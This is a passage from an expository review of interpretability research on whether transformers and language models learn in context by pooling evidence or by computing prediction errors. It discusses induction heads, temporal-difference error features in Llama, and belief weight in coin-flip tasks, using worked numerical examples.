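The architecture of a one-layer transformer also suggests that it builds each belief afresh from the tokens instead of correcting an old estimate. An attention head calculates its output from activity that exists before attention takes place. The belief at each position forms during attention and in the MLP afterwards, so the head can't use the belief at the previous position.

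Piotrowski and colleagues do, however, describe the terms as "corrections" to the prediction one would make without context. For the first token this is fully accurate, because the fixed baseline is also the current prediction. The error is 1 − 1/3, and multiplying it by a gain of 0.4 gives 0.267, which is the exact Bayesian update. An advocate of error correction could add that using a fixed baseline makes little difference. In exact inference, an A token raises the probability of state A by 0.234 after two A tokens and by 0.240 after two B tokens, so a true error signal would have changed the size of the step only slightly.

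The MLP is a better candidate for error correction. It reshapes the sum, so a token's effect on the final belief depends on the tokens before it, as it would in a system that corrects errors. But a nonlinear last step can produce that dependence on its own, as the tallying clerk's final division does without comparing anything. Nobody has shown that the MLP makes a comparison, but Piotrowski and colleagues did not work out its full calculation, so they can't rule one out.

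Deeper transformers could still compute error signals. A later attention head can use beliefs that earlier layers formed at other positions, so the network could compare a new token with an existing prediction. The best candidates for such signals come from models that predict rewards or fit a line to examples in their input.

### Circuits that pool frequencies

Even a two-layer transformer can learn from context in several ways. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained such networks on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. Each chain moves between ten visible states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They varied the number of chains in the set and compared the networks' predictions with those of several Bayesian predictors.

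A network can predict the next state by estimating the transition probabilities from the sequence itself, which works even for an unfamiliar chain. It can also memorise the chains in the training set and use the sequence only to recognise which one produced it. Both methods are Bayesian, with different priors. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them. With more chains, they abruptly learned to estimate transition probabilities, but below an estimated threshold of about 7,000 chains, further training eventually led them to memorise instead.

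Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by replacing the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average value and measuring how much the predictions changed. Early in training, the networks used the simplest circuit, which works very much like the tallying clerk. The first attention layer gave nearly equal weight to every position, so its output represented how often each state had occurred, and an MLP converted these frequencies into a prediction.

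The circuit that estimates transitions, called an induction head, uses two attention layers. The first layer copies each state into the position after it. The second finds the earlier positions that hold a copy of the current state and averages the states that occurred there. In the sequence A B A C A B A, B followed A twice and C followed it once, so the circuit predicts B with a probability of about 2/3.

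An analyst can write this average as a correction. Before the last B arrived, the estimate for B was 1/2, so the error was 1/2, and a gain of 1/3 gives 1/2 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. The network did estimate 1/2 when it processed the previous A, but the layer that computes 2/3 doesn't use that estimate, because it averages the three followers from scratch.

The memorising circuit first converts each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, then averages these vectors over the sequence. An MLP combines the average with the current state to make the prediction. To test this description, Gibson and colleagues inserted the average from one chain's sequence into the network while it processed a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted according to the first chain.

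This is good evidence that the average carries the network's belief about which chain it is seeing. By itself, it can't distinguish tallying from correcting, for the same reason that resetting the whole belief couldn't distinguish the two coin machines. The wiring is more informative because the vector for each pair depends on the two neighbouring states and not on the belief so far. An unexpected pair therefore contributes the same vector as an expected one.

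### Eliminating hypotheses

Agarwal and colleagues tested more strictly whether transformers match Bayes' rule. In one task, a hidden rule pairs each of 20 input symbols with a different output symbol. The network receives the pairs one at a time and has to predict the output for each new input. Each pair rules out one output for the remaining inputs, so the exact posterior is uniform over the outputs not yet used. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, starts at log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, and falls to 4.25 bits after one pair and 1 bit after 18 pairs, when two outputs remain. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules, so the network can't have memorised them.

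A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the exact entropy with an average error of 0.003 bits on 2,000 new rules. An MLP of similar size, without attention, was off by 1.85 bits. Eliminating used outputs doesn't require computing a prediction error. A system only has to keep a list of them and spread its probability evenly over the remaining outputs.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the transformer as eliminating hypotheses layer by layer. In the first layer, each position attends broadly to the symbols, and by the last layer it concentrates on those that are still possible. Removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold, so the network needs every layer, but this doesn't show that each layer carries out one step of elimination. Their main measure compares only outputs, and they say that their claim of exact inference is about the function from inputs to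 outputs.

Their other main task is harder for a system that simply adds up tokens. Each sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states, whose probabilities the network received at the start. A nine-layer transformer's entropy error was less than 0.0001 bits on sequences of 20 observations, the length used in training, and 0.029 bits at 50 observations. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth growth of the error as strong evidence that the network learned a recursive update, one that repeats the same step at every position. The error at 50 observations is still small, but it is nearly 400 times the error at 20, so the network's procedure probably depends somewhat on position.

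With attention switched off in the top two layers, the error remained below 0.002 bits within the training length but rose to 1.79 bits at 50 observations. Accuracy on long sequences therefore depends on communication between positions late in the network, where other positions already hold partly formed beliefs. The late layers could be comparing the current belief with a new observation, or they could be passing on a belief and multiplying it by new evidence, as the standard algorithm for hidden Markov models does. The experiment doesn't distinguish the two.

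A network's outputs are weak evidence of its mechanism, since other architectures can match or outperform transformers. Mamba, which carries a compressed state from token to token instead of using attention, had an error of 0.024 bits on the hidden Markov models, compared with 0.049 for a transformer of similar size. An LSTM matched the transformer on the pairing task, with an error of about 0.01 bits, but failed on the hidden Markov models, with an error of 0.41 bits.

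### Evidence that adds in log-odds

Researchers usually can't trace the whole circuit in a large language model, but they can check whether the model combines evidence as Bayes' rule requires. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts with up to 128 examples of an unusual behaviour. In one task, the examples were sentences about finance labelled positive, neutral or negative, but with the labels swapped, so the model had to learn their new meanings from the prompt.

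They model the log-odds that the model will adopt the new behaviour after N examples as

log-odds = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

The constant b is the log prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes later examples count for less. The researchers also steered the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activity to push it toward the behaviour. In their account, steering changes the prior, so it should add a constant to the log-odds. The next table uses invented values, with b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5, and a steering vector worth 2:

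| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The behaviour seems to appear suddenly, although the log-odds rise smoothly. Steering moves the turning point from 36 examples to 16. The measured curves had this form. On five sets of yes-or-no questions about personality and attitudes, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's held-out probabilities averaged 0.98.

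The effects of examples and steering add in log-odds. This bears on error correction because steering changes the model's belief while the input stays the same. If an example contributed less log-odds when the model already expected it, steering toward the behaviour should have weakened the examples that followed. To a good approximation, it did not. This counts against rules in which an example's evidence shrinks as the prediction error shrinks, but not against a system that corrects errors with the exact Bayesian gain, which would also add the two effects in log-odds.

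The exponent also raises a question about how Bayesian the model is. An observer who treated the examples as independent would add the same amount of log-odds for each one, which corresponds to α = 0. In the invented case, the first 4 examples add 2 to the log-odds, and examples 65 to 100 together also add 2. The model may be treating the examples as partly redundant, which can be sensible, or the formula may fit a process that isn't really Bayesian. A good fit with several free parameters can't show which is true.

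### Doubts about whether the models are Bayesian

In 2024 Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested language models for the martingale property, which Bayesian beliefs about data must have when the order of the observations carries no information. The property means that a Bayesian can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. Suppose she has seen three heads and two tails, counting those from her prior, and predicts heads with probability 0.6. A head would raise this to 0.667 and a tail would lower it to 0.5, and 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 is again 0.6. Her expected prediction error, calculated from her own beliefs, is zero. Falck and his colleagues reported that language models violated the property, and that their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

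The theory of Xie and colleagues suggests a partial reply. Order carries information in ordinary text, so a model could be a good Bayesian about text and still fail a test designed for coin flips, where order doesn't matter. In their experiments with artificial data, reordering four examples changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent. But this reply also implies that a model trained on text may use the wrong prior for the prompts used for in-context learning.

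The failures that Falck and his co-workers found aren't direct evidence about whether transformers use error signals, because a system can fail to be Bayesian either by correcting errors with the wrong gain or by forgetting part of its tally.

Researchers have more recently asked whether language models infer a hidden structure or just copy patterns from the prompt. In 2025, Park and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks over a hidden grid of sixteen words, so that each word was followed by one of its neighbours on the grid. The model's predictions improved sharply once the walk was long enough, and its internal representations came to resemble the grid. In a 2026 blog post, Arditi argued that induction heads explain the improvement, because they copy whichever word followed the current one earlier in the walk.

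In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tested the two accounts by mixing walks over a grid with walks over a ring of sixteen words, and concluded that both apply. When the two structures shared a vocabulary and each supplied half of the context, the model's representations of the words contained the grid and the ring at the same time, in separate directions. They argue that copying local transitions would have produced a single blend. They also took the difference between the model's average activity on grid walks and on ring walks and added it during new ring walks. This moved the predictions about 45 per cent of the way toward the grid, while random vectors and vectors computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

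Other parts of their evidence are weaker. The model needed more context to adopt the grid than the ring, which they attribute to a bias against complex structures, because the grid has 24 connections and the ring has 16. But a copying circuit should also take longer on the grid, since a walk of a given length passes along each connection less often. They also transplanted activity from a grid walk into a ring walk, which raised the probability of grid neighbours that had never occurred next to each other in the ring walk. But the grid walk had probably contained those pairs, so copying could have put them into the activity before the transplant. Their measure of how far the representations of connected words differ should have fallen as the model learned the structure, but it rose from 0.785 to 0.828.

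It is therefore still unclear whether this model updates a belief or copies from its context. The belief account that Kowalyshyn and colleagues fitted keeps a running total in log-odds, while an induction head averages what followed earlier occurrences of the current word. Neither account includes a step that subtracts a prediction from the next word, so the choice between them makes little difference to the question of error signals.

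## Error-like signals found inside language models

Researchers who traced small transformers found circuits that pool evidence from the context, and no step that compares a prediction with an outcome. Games with rewards are a likelier place to find one, because the standard way to learn them is to correct errors. In temporal-difference learning, the method behind the dopamine experiments, a learner can keep a separate value for each action in a situation, called a Q-value. The temporal-difference error (TD error) is then

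δ = r + γ × (highest Q-value in the next situation) − (Q-value of the action taken)

As before, r is the reward and γ is the discount. The learner adds α × δ to the action's Q-value, where α is a learning rate.

### A two-step game

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for this error inside Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model. Their prompt described a game. In each episode, the model picked left or right and saw an apple or an orange, but earned no points. It then picked left or right again, received some points, and the episode ended.

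Suppose a learner assigns a value of 5 points to the best choice at the orange and 3 points to the first choice, which leads there. When the orange appears, no reward arrives, but with γ at 0.99 the TD error is 0 + 0.99 × 5 − 3, or 1.95. With α at 0.1, the value of the first choice rises to about 3.2. If the second choice then earns 6 points, the error is 6 − 5, or 1, and its value rises to 5.1. The learner therefore updates the first choice using an error that occurs when the reward is zero.

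The model played 100 separate runs of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each run. It scored well above chance and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. Demircan and colleagues then fitted simple learning models to the choices. A Q-learner, which uses the rule above, had a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better), compared with 2,864 for a learner that ignores future rewards and 5,745 for a model that just repeats earlier choices. The gap of 135 between the first two is a real but modest advantage, meaning that the Q-learner made the choices in a typical run about 3.9 times as probable.

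The team used sparse autoencoders to examine Llama's internal activity. Llama's residual stream holds 8,192 numbers for each token, and each number usually helps represent several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild this vector from a few active "features", each of which ideally represents one thing. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and large feature activity, which leaves most features at zero. The team trained one autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 blocks, using the activity at the word just before each choice. They also ran versions of the game in which the rewards or routes changed halfway through, to produce large prediction errors.

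In block 34, one feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learner's TD error, averaged over the last four moves. It jumped when the model received unexpected points or arrived at an unexpected fruit. Setting this feature to zero before each choice significantly lowered the model's score and made its choices fit the Q-learner less well. Setting to zero the block's least error-correlated feature did not worsen this fit. Multiplying the error feature by −10 weakened the match between later blocks and both the Q-values and the errors.

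The version that Demircan and colleagues published in 2025 has the same main numbers and adds several checks. The Q-learner's advantage over the short-sighted learner was statistically significant (p = 0.001). The Q-learner also beat a reviewer's suggested rule, which favours whatever the model did in its best episode so far.

### A grid and a graph

In a second task, Llama read the moves of 50 Q-learning agents on a five-by-five grid and had to predict each next move. Agents gained one point for reaching the goal and lost one for every other step. Llama predicted better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it was not only memorising sequences of moves. Some features correlated with the agent's TD error at 0.75 or more. Switching off four of them, in four blocks from block 40 onward, clearly impaired the predictions, while switching off control features in the same blocks had very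 little effect.

The correlation is higher for the grid partly because the target is easier to match. The team averaged the grid error over the whole history, which smooths it, and an agent's errors tend to shrink as it learns. A feature that tracked how familiar the task had become might therefore correlate with them too. The published version adds a seven-by-seven grid with random starting positions, where the reviewer's rule stayed near chance and Llama still learned.

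The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk over 15 words, arranged in three groups of five, in which each word could lead to four others. It predicted the next word with 24.3 per cent accuracy, close to the 25 per cent maximum when four words are equally likely.

Demircan and colleagues compared two ways of learning such a graph. One learner counts how often each word follows each other word, like the tallying clerk. The other builds a successor representation, which estimates how often a walk starting from each word will visit every other word, with later visits counting less. It can learn these estimates from TD errors. Suppose its estimate of future visits to "gift" is 0.8 from the current word and 2 from the next word in the walk. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 2 − 0.8, or 1.

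Llama's features matched the successor representation (0.62) better than the table of counted transitions (0.49). They also matched the TD errors (0.60) far better than a measure of surprise based on the counts (0.18). Switching off the best-matching feature in block 64 cut accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent and distorted the groups in the next block. The paper reports no control feature for this experiment.

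These results don't rule out counting. A learner can calculate the successor representation from counted transitions by solving linear equations, without computing an error. Once the representation is accurate, the TD error equals the discount times the difference between the expected visits from the new word and their average over the four possible new words. A feature that encoded the walk's position on the graph would correlate somewhat with that difference.

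### Whether the feature is an error signal

The lesions show that Llama uses something that resembles a TD error. An error signal must also change with the prediction when the outcome stays the same, and it must feed the update in the right amount. The rival interpretations are easiest to separate with invented numbers:

| Points expected | Points received | Reward signal | Unsigned surprise | TD error |
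|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −4 |

The evidence against a plain reward signal is fairly good, because the block 34 feature jumped when the route changed even though arriving at a fruit never earned points. The evidence against unsigned surprise is weaker. A signal that treats positive and negative errors alike is unlikely to have a correlation of 0.58 with a signed error unless most of the large errors had the same sign. Neither reward task included a direct comparison with the absolute size of the error.

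A feature that represents the value of the new situation is harder to exclude, because that value is one of the terms in the TD error. If an apple is worth 4 points and an orange 8, such a feature would jump the first time a changed route led to an orange. It would stay high on every later visit, whereas a true error would fade as the model learned to predict oranges.

Like the averaging machine, Llama might also store a result and an expectation without ever subtracting one from the other. A sparse autoencoder's feature is a weighted sum with negative totals set to zero, so it could compute the difference itself. Switching the feature off would then disturb both stored quantities, and performance would suffer even though Llama never computed an error. However, a weighted sum is a simple operation, so the autoencoder can't add much computation that Llama didn't do.

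Changing only the model's value prediction could settle whether it corrects errors. Demircan and colleagues found features that track Q-values, so an experimenter could try to change the value used in the comparison from 5 to 7 while keeping the points received at 6 and the stored estimate at 5. If the model corrects errors, the error should change from 1 to −1, and the estimate should end at 4.9 instead of 5.1. Demircan and colleagues intervened on the error features and on controls, but never on the value prediction alone. Multiplying a feature by −10 is also a crude test, because the features are never negative in ordinary operation.

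The Llama feature is distinct enough to switch off, and the model's choices depend on it. The evidence that it follows the prediction is only correlational, and no one has yet tested this by disturbing the prediction. As with dopamine, even passing every test would not make the learning Bayesian.

### Computing residuals or adding sums

Transformers can compute temporal-difference (TD) errors. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a construction by Wang and co-workers in which hand-chosen weights make each layer perform one step of TD learning on all the examples in the prompt. Suppose three visits to the same situation earn 4, 6 and 8 points, each visit ends the game, and each layer's step size is 0.2. The estimate starts at 0, so the errors are 4, 6 and 8. The first layer adds 0.2 times their sum, 18, which raises the estimate to 3.6.

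For rewards of 4, 6 and 8, the first layer's estimate of 3.6 leaves errors of 0.4, 2.4 and 4.4. The second layer then raises the estimate to 5.04, toward the average of 6. Working through the weights shows that the slot that first held each reward now holds its remaining error. If someone raised the 0.4 to 1.4, the second layer would give 5.24. Changing an error changes the estimate, so these are error signals in the strict sense. But they shrink from layer to layer and do not arrive one by one with each new observation, so a researcher who looked only for a burst after each surprising token could miss them.

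Other transformers may reach the same answer without computing errors, and older work on in-context linear regression shows how hard it is to tell. In 2022 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues showed that transformers trained to fit lines to examples in their input can implement gradient descent, which computes residuals (the gaps between the fitted and actual values), or closed-form solutions, which need not. For a line through the origin fitted to the points (1, 3) and (2, 5), six gradient steps of size 0.1, starting from a slope of 0, give a slope of 2.559. Ridge regression, a closed-form method that pulls the slope slightly toward zero, divides the sum of the products (1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13) by the sum of the squared x-values (1 + 4 = 5) plus a small penalty. With a penalty of 0.08, it also gives 2.559. Only gradient descent calculates how far each point lies from the line, but at this precision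 it is impossible to tell from the outputs which method a network used.

### Errors in other models

The published paper repeats most of the analyses on two more models, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Neither played the two-step game as well as Llama, but both contained features with similar correlations, and the grid and graph results closely matched the originals. The replications include no lesions, so the causal evidence comes only from Llama.

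Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for TD errors as a model works through a maths problem. They defined the value of a half-written solution as the probability that the model will finish it correctly, and estimated this by having the model complete the solution many times. If two in ten completions succeed when started just before a paragraph and seven in ten succeed when started just after it, the paragraph has a TD error of about 0.5. Xu and colleagues found that fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer were enough to predict these errors, and called them "dopamine neurons" by analogy with the brain. Most of the models had been trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, so this is not a replication of Llama's learning from a prompt.

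One of Xu and colleagues' experiments comes closer to intervening on the prediction itself. They first identified "value neurons", from which a small network could predict whether the model would answer correctly. When they set these neurons to zero in early layers, the dopamine neurons in later layers no longer predicted the errors, while zeroing random neurons had little effect. This is what should happen if the network computes the error from its own value estimate. But zeroing value neurons in a single layer also cut one model's accuracy on maths problems from 75.2 per cent to between 1.2 and 37 per cent, depending on the layer. A model that has lost most of its ability to reason may lose many signals at once. Showing that a small shift in the value produces a matching shift in the error would be much better evidence, and Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary.

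The readout is a two-layer network trained to predict the error from the activity at the end of a paragraph, and it can combine quantities in ways that a single weighted sum can't. If the activity contains the old value and the new value, the readout could do the subtraction itself. Using its scores to choose among candidate paragraphs raised average accuracy from 66.1 per cent with random choice to 72.3 per cent. The scores are therefore informative, but this doesn't show that the language model uses the same information when it works alone.

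### How firmly a model holds an estimate

The error form needs a gain as well as an error signal. For a Bayesian, the gain depends on how much evidence supports the current estimate. After one head and one tail from a flat prior, the gain is 1/5, and another head raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.6. Twenty heads in forty flips also give an estimate of 0.5, but the gain is then 1/43, and another head raises the estimate only to 0.512.

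In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the content of a language model's belief, which is its current prediction, from the belief's weight, which is the number of new observations that the prediction is worth. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, evidence about a coin in several forms, including a written record of up to 64 flips and a summary that stated only the number of heads and tails. They then added new flips, usually sixteen, and measured how strongly the final answer depended on the old proportion of heads and on the new one. The weight is the effect of the old proportion divided by the effect of the new one, multiplied by the number of new flips. For a Bayesian with a flat prior, 64 old flips and 16 new ones, the effects are 64/82 and 16/82, so the weight is 64.

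A record and its summary should be interchangeable, because the counts are a sufficient statistic. In the models they were not. The 64 flips were worth between 20 and 53 observations as a record and between 9 and 151 as a summary, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The next table shows what these weights would mean for a Bayesian with a flat prior who currently predicts 0.5 and then sees one more head:

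| Weight of the belief | Gain on the next flip | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (lowest for a summary) | 0.083 | 0.542 |
| 20 (lowest for a record) | 0.043 | 0.522 |
| 64 (correct) | 0.015 | 0.507 |
| 151 (highest for a summary) | 0.006 | 0.503 |

In a more direct test, Li and colleagues chose records and summaries that had led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same flips to both. In four of six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In a fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. In most of the models tested, sixteen new flips stated as a count moved the estimate about twice as far as the same flips written out.

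### What the weights imply for each form

Neither way of writing the update describes these models exactly. A correcting system would need a gain that shrank as evidence accumulated, but these models' effective gain also varies with layout and question wording. A system with an accurate running total would give a record and its counts the same weight, and these models don't. The weights alone can't distinguish the two forms, because both clerks would score exactly 64.

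Changing a stored estimate is a more informative test. Suppose the correcting clerk's page shows a mean of 0.5 and a total of 66, and someone changes the mean to 0.7. After eight heads and eight tails, he will report 0.66 instead of 0.5, so about 80 per cent of the change remains. If someone changes only the last estimate the tallying clerk announced, her next estimate is unaffected because she calculates it from her tallies.

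Li and colleagues added a steering vector once, at the end of a record of flips, to shift a model's prediction. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, at most 12 per cent of the shift remained after sixteen new flips in Llama-3.1-8B, and at most 24 per cent in Qwen3-8B. When the predictions differed because the records differed, 42 and 43 per cent of the difference remained. A neutral passage of the same length left the shift in place, so the new evidence removed it, rather than the extra length.

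This counts against the idea that these two models carry an estimate forward and correct it. Li and colleagues propose that the models work out each answer again from the text instead of keeping a count. That is closer to the additive form, with a sum that weights the flips unevenly. However, the vector might have changed the model's answer without changing any estimate it stores. In Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, 40 per cent of the shift survived, compared with 29 per cent for a difference between records. Three quarters of its layers pass a running state from token to token instead of attending to the earlier text. That state can hold a tally as easily as an estimate, so this result does not reveal an error signal either.

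Li and colleagues also tried to transfer the weight itself by copying the activity at the last positions of a record of 64 flips into a record of 8. In Qwen3.8-27B, the short record was still worth about 2 observations, compared with 21 for the long one. Either clerk's method would need a total stored at those positions, and that total should have moved with the copy.

The models came close to the correct weight when they reasoned in writing first. Three of the open models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave 64 flips the weight of 58 to 67 observations in either form. When a model miscounted, its answer matched the wrong count. Because these models wrote out the running total, a reader can check that the update is a sum.
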